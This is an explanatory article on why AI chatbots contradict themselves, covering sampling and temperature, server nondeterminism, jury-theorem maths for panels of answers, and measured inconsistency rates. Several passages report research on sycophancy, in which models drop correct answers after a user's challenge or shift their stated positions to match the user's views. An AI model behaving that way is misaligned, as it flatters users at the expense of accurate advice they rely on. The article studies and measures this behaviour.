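# When an AI system gives contradictory answers: effects on trust and decisions, and whether to show the disagreement or resolve it

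## What it means for an AI system to contradict itself

An AI system contradicts itself when it gives two answers to the same question that cannot both be true. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do this because chance plays a part in every answer they produce. People are used to experts disagreeing with one another, but they are less used to a single adviser reversing its answer within minutes, in the same assured tone and with no new facts.

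Suppose a person has a pain in their side that began at lunchtime. That evening, they ask a chatbot whether they need to see a doctor tonight, and it tells them to wait until morning. Still uneasy, they ask again in a new conversation and get the same answer. When they ask a third time, the chatbot tells them to go now.

The first two replies favored waiting and the third did not, though neither of the first two gave any sign that another reply might differ. Is the two-to-one split evidence about the pain? Will seeing all three answers lead the person to a better decision or a worse one? Should the chatbot have resolved the disagreement before replying? Machine-learning researchers have worked mostly on the first question and researchers who run user experiments mostly on the second, while the third requires both kinds of research.

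### Where the different answers come from

A language model has no stored reply to look up. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step it computes a score for each token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

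T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the system favors the highest-scoring token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service system has four possible next steps, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
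| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, the program picks a token other than the most probable one more than a third of the time. It generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose slice of that range contains the number. It then adds this token to the text and computes new scores for the next one, so an early draw affects everything after it. A reply about the pain that opens with "Most" will probably go on to explain that most such pains pass. "Reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, sample the tokens in that chain the same way, so the final answer can depend on a draw that the user never sees.

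An ordinary chatbot shows only one sample of the answers its model could give. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) argues that this design hides the variability behind the answer and encourages people to see a text predictor as a knowledgeable expert.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model choose the highest-scoring token every time. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) says the same input should then give the same output, "at least theoretically". Commercial services can still vary. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a server handles requests from many users in batches, that the batch size can change the order in which the machine adds numbers, and that the resulting rounding differences can swap two tokens with nearly equal scores. A more serious problem is that repeatable answers need not be accurate. A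 model that advises waiting in 64 samples out of 100 may advise waiting every time at temperature zero, which hides the other 36 answers without giving the advice a better basis.

Besides random sampling, differences in context can lead a model to contradict itself. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own conversation and context. The context is all the text the model receives, including the question, the developer's instructions, remembered facts about the user, documents and search results. Two instances of the same model share everything they learned in training but may share little else. If only one has a remembered note that the person had abdominal surgery last month, the two are in effect answering different questions. The differences grow when the instances work as agents, meaning that they also use tools and act on the results. Hydari and Iqbal describe a database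 query that selects "active" records in one run and "active" or "pending" records in another. The queries differ by a few tokens, but the database returns different rows, and the two runs then reason from different evidence.

When samples from an identical context contradict each other, this shows that the model's probabilities are split, but instances with different contexts may disagree only because one context included a fact the other lacked. In that case, the sensible response is to find the fact rather than count votes, which would discard it.

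### Four ways to get a second answer

The person with the pain asked the same question, word for word, in a new conversation. This is the clearest case of self-contradiction because nothing changed except the random sampling that produced the answer.

People more often reword. "Do I need a doctor tonight?" becomes "Is this urgent?", and the answer should stay put. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the requirement as f(g(x)) = f(x), where x is the question, g a change that ought not to matter and f the model's answer. Their point is that nobody can detect a violation by reading one reply, because each reply looks coherent by itself. (They call the property "self-consistency". The same word more often names a method: sample several answers from one model and return the most frequent.)

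Rewording a question can change an AI system's answer even when its output involves no randomness. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-4.1, paraphrased factual and mathematical questions with random sampling turned off, and answers still changed with the phrasing. They had filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning, and human annotators who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset, that both versions asked the same thing. In real use, however, a worried person who rephrases a question usually reveals a new detail, and an answer that changes because of that detail is not a contradiction.

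A challenge differs from both because the model's first answer is now part of the context. According to *Certainty robustness* (2026), a model asked "Are you sure?" should keep a correct answer and change only a wrong one. Early results fell well short of this. In a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues (cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, 2026), models changed 46% of their answers after a bare challenge, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Researchers usually classify this as sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user.

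That label covers only half of what a challenge does. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told four small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after multiple-choice questions, and counted repairs as well as surrenders. When one of them, Qwen3-4B, had only 96 tokens for its reply, it dropped 8.4% of its right answers and fixed 12.3% of its wrong ones, and accuracy slipped by 1.3 points, a change within the margin of error. With 1,024 tokens it dropped 13.6% and fixed 43.2%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The arithmetic is simple. If a is the share of answers right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, then

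change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

and the challenge helps only while a is below c/(c + k), about 76% for this model with long replies. A model that is usually right has more to lose from being asked. Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the rates themselves may not carry over to the large commercial systems, though the formula does.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection, because an answer might have changed anyway. On 240 short moral cases, models that could see their own earlier verdict reversed it far less often than fresh, independent draws would have. Asking again in the same conversation therefore makes a model look steadier than it is, and opening a new one is a better check. The wording of the objection also matters. The models'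 rankings when a user disputed the answer were almost unrelated to their rankings when the user stated the opposite opinion (an average correlation of −0.01). A fairly confident contrary opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of reversal by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild dispute raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the dispute had the larger effect, 21.7 points against 13.1.

In the remaining case, the person consults a panel of several AI advisers, whose answers appear side by side. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, compare this to seeking a second opinion in medicine. The comparison is weaker when the advisers are all instances of one model, because they have the same training and may make the same mistakes.

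### Which differences are contradictions

Most pairs of answers differ in some way, and most of the differences are harmless. The differences fall into five types, illustrated here with the example of the pain in the side.

| Type | How the two answers differ | Example | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main answer | Different verdicts, with different supporting details | "Wait until morning" against "Go now" | Yes |
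| Detail content | Same verdict and same amount of detail, but other details | Wait, because there is no fever; wait, because the pain is mild | Only if the details clash |
| Detail volume | Same verdict, but one answer has more details | One answer adds a point about diet | No |
| Detail expansion | Same verdict and details, but one answer elaborates on them | "Rest" against "Rest, lying on your back" | No |
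| Paraphrase | Same content in other words | "Wait until morning" against "It can keep until tomorrow" | No |

The table slightly oversimplifies medical advice. Suppose one reply is "wait" and another is "wait, but go at once if a fever starts". These agree by the definition, since both can be true, but a person who reads only the first may stay at home with a fever. Conversely, "probably a pulled muscle, so wait" and "probably a pulled muscle, but go to be safe" give the same diagnosis but differ on how much risk to accept. An automatic check that compares verdicts would miss the first pair and flag the second, so any count of contradictions depends on which parts of the answers are compared. Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem because the answer is a single letter, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from them.

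### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

Contradictions can affect both people's trust in a system and their reliance on it, which are different things. Trust is an attitude, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a definition of it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice. The two are only loosely linked. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between stated trust and following the AI's recommendation, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with it. People who trusted the system less also made more use of the underlying evidence. A contradiction that lowers trust may therefore do no harm to decisions, and could even improve them.

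The thing worth wanting is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the advice is wrong. To observe it, an experimenter has to know what the person thought beforehand. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed, 20 had participants answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. Three measures come out of this design, with formulas that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes out:

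- The switch fraction is the number of times the person changed to the AI's answer, divided by the number of times the two disagreed at first.
- The share of correct advice adopted (RAIR in the literature, for relative AI reliance) covers the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right. It is the proportion in which the person switched to the right answer.
- The share of correct own answers kept (RSR, relative self-reliance) covers the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong. It is the proportion in which the person held firm.

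In a hypothetical example, a person and an AI initially disagree on 30 yes-or-no questions, with the AI right on 20 and the person right on 10. The person switches to the AI's answer on 14 of the 20 and 4 of the 10, so the switch fraction is 18/30, or 60%. They adopt 70% of the AI's correct advice and keep 60% of their own correct answers. Someone who always obeyed the AI would have a switch fraction of 100%, adopting all of its correct advice but keeping none of their own correct answers. The switch fraction alone therefore can't be used to distinguish good judgement from obedience.

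These measures all assume that the AI gives one answer. When a panel disagrees, Tsuchiya and Baba count the majority's answer as the advice. This convention is workable but gives an odd result in the running example. A person who first meant to wait, reads all three answers and then goes to the doctor counts as having rejected the AI's advice, even though one of the three answers was to go. If there are only two answers and they disagree, there is no majority, so the measures are undefined.

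### What the system could do

Suppose the chatbot generates the three answers itself before it replies. It could show all of them, two for waiting and one for going, each with its reasons. This is the fullest form of surfacing, and it leaves a worried person with no medical training to weigh the answers. The chatbot could instead resolve the split and give one answer, which might be "wait", because that is the majority answer, or "go", because a missed emergency is worse than a wasted trip. The person then gets clear advice but no warning that the question was close. Or it could resolve the split and report the remaining doubt, recommending one course while adding that one of the three answers was the opposite, and perhaps which new symptom would change the recommendation. That works only if people understand such a statement and act on it sensibly.

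A chatbot that draws a single sample has done none of these things, but to the user its reply looks exactly like one reached by resolving a disagreement.

Families of intensive-care patients are a useful comparison. A surrogate, the relative or friend who makes decisions for a patient who cannot, may hear conflicting accounts from several clinicians and has little means of checking any of them. Hospitals have also tried resolving the disagreement first, by having the clinicians agree on what to tell the family before meeting them.

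## What a split among answers says about the truth: the theory

Suppose the person with the pain in their side has three answers, two for waiting and one for going, and wants to know how likely it is that waiting is right. The mathematics for this dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, proved what is now called Condorcet's jury theorem. It concerns K jurors who vote independently on a question with two possible verdicts, one of them correct. Each juror has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as jurors join (in pairs, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as K grows.

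The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) likens jurors' votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share of correct tosses settles near p, the probability that any one toss is correct. Because p is above one half, the correct side ends up with the majority. With samples in place of jurors, this is the argument for self-consistency, meaning a vote among samples.

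Asking three times and taking the majority answer can improve accuracy, but the answers will often contradict each other. Suppose each answer is independently right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. The majority is right if all three answers are right (probability p³) or exactly two are (3p²q). At p = 0.8, that makes 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%, against 80% for a single answer. The three answers agree only if all are right or all are wrong, so the chance of some disagreement is 1 − p³ − q³, which is 48% at p = 0.8.

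### More answers bring more visible disagreement

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, turned that side effect into a general result. They kept Condorcet's assumptions and asked how often a user would see a panel split, with at least two votes on each side. (They set the bar at two because one adviser's slip can explain a lone dissenter.) Only four outcomes fall short of such a split: no answer right, one right, all but one right, and all right. Subtracting their probabilities from 1 gives, for panels of four or more,

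chance of a visible split = 1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

For any p below 1, this rises towards certainty as K grows. With 20 answers that are each 90% likely to be right, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees a split about 61% of the time. Twenty such answers include two wrong ones on average, and in a very large panel the dissenting share approaches q, so disagreement on that scale is normal even when the panel is reliable.

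The reliability of the majority and the chance of a split both approach 1 as the panel grows, so Sasahara and colleagues compared how quickly they do so. In large panels, each added answer multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq) and the chance of a near-unanimous panel by roughly p. These factors are equal when p² = 4pq, which means p = 4q, or p = 4/5. A split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority if the accuracy p is below 4/5, but never if it is 4/5 or higher. A split first becomes the more likely outcome at 6 answers when p is 0.6, at 14 when p is 0.7 and at 32 when p is 0.75.

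This crossing is easy to overinterpret. A panel can be split and right at once, and at p = 0.7 with 14 answers it is both about 89% of the time. Splits are also common well above the line, as the 20-answer case shows. A developer also can't locate the crossing from a model's average score alone. If half the questions have p = 0.51 and half have p = 0.89, the average is 0.7, but at 14 answers a correct majority is still more likely than a split (76% against 73%). When every question has p = 0.7, the split is more likely. Sasahara and colleagues offer the crossing as a guide to which panel sizes are worth testing on users, and leave open which way of presenting the answers is best.

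### Only the margin counts

The jury theorem averages over every vote that might have occurred, but the person with the pain has one particular vote in front of them. Assume for now that "wait" and "go" were equally likely to be right before they asked, and that h answers favor waiting while k favor going. If waiting is right, the probability of exactly those answers is p^h × q^k. If going is right, it is q^h × p^k. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of (p/q)^(h−k) in favor of waiting, so

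chance that the leading verdict is right = 1 ÷ (1 + (q/p)^m)

where m is the vote margin, h − k. The size of the panel has dropped out, because each pair of opposing answers cancels: one multiplies the odds by p/q and the other by q/p.

A two-to-one split has a margin of 1, and with m = 1 the formula gives p. For the person who has asked three times and received two "waits" and a "go", the majority answer is therefore 80% likely to be right, the same as a single answer. The 89.6% figure is an average over two situations. In 52% of cases the answers are unanimous, and then they are right 98.5% of the time; in the other 48% they split, and the majority is right 80% of the time. All of the benefit of asking three times comes from the cases where the answers agree. A chatbot that took a majority vote and labeled every result "90% reliable" would overstate the reliability of two-to-one results.

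The same holds for larger panels. With 14 answers at p = 0.7, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6, so people who trust the panel less after a narrow vote may be right to do so.

List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, shows how odd the formula is. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a vote of 507 to 493 is better evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. List also restored the probability of each verdict before anyone votes, which Condorcet's own formula had left out. That probability matters a good deal for the pain.

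### When the minority answer should decide

"Waiting is probably right" does not settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes differ in cost. Suppose a needless trip to the doctor costs 1 unit and a missed emergency costs 20. Both numbers are invented, and a real missed emergency could be far worse. Going is the cheaper choice whenever the chance of an emergency, times 20, exceeds the chance of no emergency, which happens once an emergency is more than 1/21 likely, or about 4.8%. With p = 0.8 and even odds to begin with, the possible votes come out like this:

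| Three answers | Chance of an emergency | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of going | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wait, 0 go | 1.5% | 0.31 | 0.98 | Wait |
| 2 wait, 1 go | 20% | 4.00 | 0.80 | Go |
| 1 wait, 2 go | 80% | 16.00 | 0.20 | Go |
| 0 wait, 3 go | 98.5% | 19.69 | 0.02 | Go |

If the chatbot answers "wait" twice and "go" once, the person should go, even though there is probably no emergency. If the third answer had also been "wait", staying at home would have been the better choice. A majority vote inside the chatbot would have discarded the "go" answer and returned "wait".

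List's general rule is that if a person needs confidence c before acting on a verdict, and both verdicts began equally likely, the votes must favor it by a margin of at least log(c/(1 − c)) ÷ log(p/q). Here c is 20/21 and the formula gives 2.16, so waiting needs a margin of 3. Votes of 3 to 0 and 12 to 9 both meet that, but 2 to 1 does not, although two thirds is a larger proportion than 12 out of 21. Rules that require a fixed proportion of the votes, like those of many juries and committees, therefore follow the evidence poorly when Condorcet's assumptions hold.

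Even odds were a convenient starting point, but they aren't realistic for a pain that began at lunchtime. If only one such pain in 20 is an emergency, a two-to-one vote for waiting lowers the chance to 1.3%, and the person can stay at home. With these costs, the lone "go" changes the right decision only if the chance of an emergency was between about 17% and 76% before the person asked. Below that range, waiting is better whether the vote for it is three-to-nil or two-to-one, and above it, going is better after either vote.

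The calculation also assumes that the chatbot is equally good at recognizing emergencies and harmless pains. A chatbot that leans toward "wait" might answer "go" in 60% of real emergencies and "wait" in 95% of harmless cases. Each "go" would then multiply the odds of an emergency by 12 (0.6 ÷ 0.05), while each "wait" would multiply them by 0.42 (0.4 ÷ 0.95). Starting from even odds, two "waits" and a "go" would leave a 68% chance of an emergency, so the minority answer would probably be right. If the two accuracies were swapped, so that the chatbot leaned toward "go", the same three answers would leave a 1.6% chance. Interpreting a split therefore requires knowing which way the system tends to err, which users of commercial chatbots can rarely find out.

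Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested how much the relative severity of errors matters when choosing a voting rule. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that had to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They then compared simple majority rule with rules that set the required number of approvals according to the severity of each type of error. Majority rule had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Setting the threshold by severity, while still treating errors as independent, cut the loss to 52.50, and allowing for correlated errors as well cut it to 50.77. About four fifths of the improvement came from accounting for severity, in tests where one type of error was never more than four times as severe as the other.

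### When nobody knows how accurate the answers are

The person with the pain doesn't know that p is 0.8. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, instead treated every accuracy between one half and 1 as equally likely beforehand and used the vote itself as evidence of accuracy. The size of the panel then matters again, because a close vote in a big panel suggests that the question is hard. A unanimous vote of 10 gives the leading verdict a 99.95% chance of being right, whereas 56 votes to 44 gives it 88.39%, even though the margin is 12 votes rather than 10.

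Their formula also changes the results for the running example. It gives 75% after a single answer, 94% after three that agree, and 69% after a two-to-one split. A person who asks twice more and gets one answer of each kind should now be slightly less confident in waiting than after the first answer, instead of equally confident, because the disagreement is a sign that the chatbot is less reliable on this question. This seems closer to an ordinary user's position than the version with a known p, although the assumption that the chatbot is never worse than a coin toss is still generous.

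### When the answers share their mistakes

Sampling a language model in separate conversations does not guarantee the independence that Condorcet's theorem assumes. Independence looks like the safest of his assumptions here because each answer is generated without access to the others, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring independence from a lack of communication. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, and if a witness lies convincingly, they will tend to go wrong together. Samples from one model similarly share the same training and question.

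Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply this to repeated sampling. For a fixed question, samples behave almost exactly like independent draws. But p differs from question to question, and on some questions the model's most common answer is wrong. Taking more samples then makes that wrong answer more likely to be the most common one in the sample. The user can't tell which kind of question they have asked, so from their point of view, one wrong answer makes it more likely that the next is wrong too.

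A hypothetical model shows how much this changes. It is right 95% of the time on three quarters of questions and 35% of the time on the rest, for an average of 80%.

| | 80% accurate on every question | 95% on most questions, 35% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is right | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three is right | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| The three answers disagree | 48% | 27.8% |
| Majority is right after a two-to-one split | 80% | 58.1% |
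| Unanimous answer is right | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| All three answers are wrong | 0.8% | 6.9% |
| Majority of a vast number is right | 100% | 75% |

Voting has lost nearly all its advantage over asking once, and with enough samples it does worse. Splits are rarer but more informative, because most of them come from the hard questions. If a chatbot were built on such a model, there would be a much stronger case for telling the user about a split, and users would have much less reason to trust an answer because it was unanimous.

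The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the underlying problem as a tension between Condorcet's two main assumptions. To make the votes independent, one has to hold fixed everything that influences them all, including how misleading the question is. But for the misleading questions, the voters are then more often wrong than right. The realistic version of the theorem keeps the first part and gives up the second. If the easy questions outweigh the misleading ones at every distance from one half, larger groups still do better, but they approach a ceiling below certainty. (The model in the table fails that condition, which is why its vast majority does worse than a single answer.)

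A panel of different models has a ceiling of its own. In Li and Hai's theory, each adviser's judgement is part common factor and part individual noise, and adding advisers averages away only the noise. If ρ is the correlation between the advisers' underlying judgements and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

At p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5 this comes to 11.7%. Adding more advisers of the same kind will not lower it. Measured correlations are high. Li and Hai put the average at about 0.6 for open models from different families, and the median at 1.00 for repeated samples of one model. The 1.00 figure is compatible with Bay and Yearick's near-independence because Li and Hai compared answers across many questions, so shared difficulty counts as correlation, while Bay and Yearick held the question fixed.

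Correlated errors do not always make a majority less accurate. With three voters, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves that majority accuracy falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p as correlation rises, but the proof depends on a particular model of how errors cluster. Sasahara and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose three advisers are all correct half the time, exactly two are correct 30% of the time, and none is correct the remaining 20%. Each adviser is 70% accurate and their errors are positively correlated, yet the majority is correct 80% of the time, slightly more than the 78.4% for independent advisers. The effect of correlation depends on whether advisers tend to err one at a time, so that the others can outvote the mistake, or all together.

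### Unanimous and wrong

When every answer is wrong, the user can't tell from the verdicts, because three "waits" look the same whether they are right or wrong. With 14 independent answers at p = 0.7, all of them are wrong about once in 20 million questions. When Sasahara and colleagues simulated correlated panels of the same size and accuracy, this happened about once in 2,000 questions at a correlation of 0.2 and once in 66 at 0.5. Splits also became rarer, falling from 95% of questions to 82.5% and 63%. A drop in disagreement can therefore mean that a panel has become more accurate or that its members have begun to make mistakes together.

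More agreement can make a conclusion less likely to be true. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is wrong 30% of the time, but 1% of pots contain a contaminant that makes it read "Britain" 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. The probability that the pot is British rises with the first few "Britain" results and is highest after five. If every later result is also "Britain", the probability falls back towards 50%, because such an unreliable test is unlikely to give a long run of identical results unless the pot is contaminated.

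The same thing can happen with the pain in the side. Suppose that on 1% of questions something in the wording makes the chatbot answer "wait" regardless of the facts, and that otherwise it is 80% accurate. Starting from even odds, four "waits" in a row lower the chance of an emergency to 2.7%, but ten raise it back to 7.9%, which is above the 4.8% at which going becomes the better choice. The effect is probably milder in real chatbots, and because many questions are easy, ten identical answers are usually no cause for suspicion. But asking the same model again cannot rule out a mistake built into the model or the question, so a person who wants more certainty needs another source, such as a thermometer or a nurse.

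### What the votes leave out

All of these models treat an answer as a vote and leave out the reasons given for it, which can be more useful than the vote itself. If the lone "go" answer mentions that pain moving to the lower right can mean appendicitis, the person can press there to check. Sasahara and colleagues recommend that designers keep a minority warning of serious risk visible even when the system presents a single reconciled answer.

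Much of what people ask also falls outside the two-verdict setting. When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win with well under half the votes, because the wrong votes are split among several answers. Some questions, such as whether a policy is fair, have no correct answer for a majority to find, and settling on one answer would only hide the disagreement.

The theory's largest omission is what people actually conclude from a split. The formulas give the chance that someone will see one and what an ideal reasoner should conclude from it. Sasahara and colleagues only hypothesize about real people's reactions, proposing that greater visible dissent never reduces the effort of reconciling the answers and never makes people more willing to follow a correct majority. They leave the testing to experiments with panels of AI advisers. In the running example, a reader who takes the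 lone "go" for a glitch will stay at home, just as they would have if the chatbot had hidden it. Another may decide that a system that contradicts itself is worthless and ignore all three answers, including the one that should have sent them to the doctor.

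## How often models contradict themselves, and what that predicts

The theory predicted how often answers would disagree, given the accuracy of each answer. Measured rates in real models vary widely by task. On short questions with one right answer, the best current model contradicts itself less than once in 200 questions. But when models pick the top findings from a set of documents, most of those findings change from one run to the next.

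### The same prompt, word for word

The newest figures come from a test of easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put 544 short tasks to 18 recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six times each. One task shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. People working with pen and paper got 91% of a sample of these tasks right, typically in about a minute. From the six runs, the researchers calculated what a user would see in any four:

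| Model | All four right | Some right, some wrong | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 93.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 76.3% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 60.9% | 24.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |

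The middle column almost entirely measures self-contradiction, since only about 5% of the failures were refusals or unfinished replies. The flagship models at the top rarely contradict themselves on these tasks, while the small, cheap models at the bottom do so on a quarter or more. Rates in everyday use are probably lower, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed. On the other hand, they ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, which many users will not have switched on.

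Rates for ordinary advice are in a similar range. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions about online security to five models, ten times each. GPT 5.5 answered consistently on 97.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4% and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. The standard was lenient, since a question passed if an automatic score for how far the ten answers implied one another averaged above 0.5, so some pairs could still conflict. When asked whether HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, makes a site safe, Claude 4.7 said in one run that it guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored 9 or higher for quality, so grading each answer separately would not have revealed the contradiction.

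In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journals was true or false. GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses (72.9% correctly and 13.9% wrongly) and contradicted itself at least once on the other 13.2%. A year earlier, GPT-3.5 had contradicted itself on 19.8%. In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Cicek recalls several hypotheses with five verdicts of "true" and five of "false". SciTechDaily understated the model's consistency when it reported that ChatGPT "produced consistent results for only about 73% of the cases", because that figure leaves out the hypotheses that GPT-5 mini judged wrongly all ten times.

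Models are far less consistent on open-ended tasks. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) gave eight models the same 100 customer comments and asked each question ten times, such as what the top three complaints were. For every pair of runs, they measured the share of listed themes that had no counterpart in the other run. If two runs each list five themes and have two in common, the share is 60%. Claude Fable 5 was the most consistent model, with an average of 62%, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 71% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 88%. A manager who asked twice would get two mostly different lists of top complaints, and each would be plausible enough to act on.

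Larger models are generally more consistent. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) ran open models ten times on identical questions about cities and found that the make-up of the output varied between runs by about 9 percentage points for models with 1 billion parameters and about 4 for those with 8 billion or more. It is less clear whether longer reasoning helps. In that study, one small model with its reasoning mode switched on was among the least stable. Kelly and colleagues, however, found that more reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon. They grouped their tasks into families of four similar prompts and ran each prompt four times. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of families that the model got entirely right from 63.1% to 80.5%. The gain came mostly from text and arithmetic, and extra reasoning barely helped on tasks that depend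 on looking at a picture.

### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Even at temperature zero, commercial servers can give different answers to the same prompt, because the number of requests processed together affects the order in which the machine adds numbers. The order matters because computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each step. On a machine that keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. If the machine adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders produces 102 different totals.

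According to *LLM-42* (2026), the chip divides up additions differently depending on how much it has to process at once (the batch size). That depends on other people's traffic, and Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines as calling this varying load the primary reason nearly all such services give varying answers. The variation isn't random, since the same batch size produces the same sums, but users can't control how much traffic others create.

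In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small open model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, always where the two leading tokens were nearly tied. At that rate, a 300-token reply has a 43% chance of containing at least one change, which can alter everything after it. When they had a small model write out answers to school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. The rate of actual contradiction is presumably lower, because two answers can differ in wording and still reach the same number.

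In the same study, the effect disappeared with texts of 512 tokens, but with 384 it came back at smaller batch sizes. A developer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the system was perfectly repeatable.

Providers can force the additions into a fixed order, but this slows the system down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for LMSYS's serving software, compared with 61.5% for the version that Thinking Machines had published.

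### New wording, whole conversations and agents

Rewording a question produces more contradictions than repeating it, at least in the models for which good figures exist. Faghih and colleagues tested models on sets of rewordings of the same question and found that GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results on 8% of sets in competition mathematics and 30% in short factual questions. For the factual questions, they also counted it as a conflict when the model answered one version and declined another. The highest rate was 48%, for a tiny model on school mathematics.

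Average scores hide nearly all of this inconsistency. One small model in the study scored 16.9% on a set of factual questions, both in their original wording and by majority vote across the paraphrases. The two results differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. The models studied date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest ones may do better.

Kelly and colleagues' families of four prompts come close to an updated test. GPT-6.2 Astra got every prompt right in all four runs in 92.4% of the families, Claude Fable 5.2 in 73.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 18.6%. The right answer sometimes differs between the prompts in a family, so getting one wrong isn't strictly a contradiction. The failures do show how uneven a model's competence can be. Among the top twelve models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts, and the model got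 the other three right in every run.

In longer conversations, the user is an additional and stronger influence on the assistant's answers. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had simulated users hold five-turn conversations with 13 assistants about 38 topics, most of them contested, such as the death penalty. Some users argued for a claim and some against it. When the users asked directly for the assistant's opinion, its final position followed theirs at a median rate of 50%. When they argued their side without asking, the rate was 79%. Two people with opposite views may therefore reach opposite conclusions using the same system, each believing that it agreed with them independently. This influence differs from chance variation, and rerunning the conversation with the same user would not expose it.

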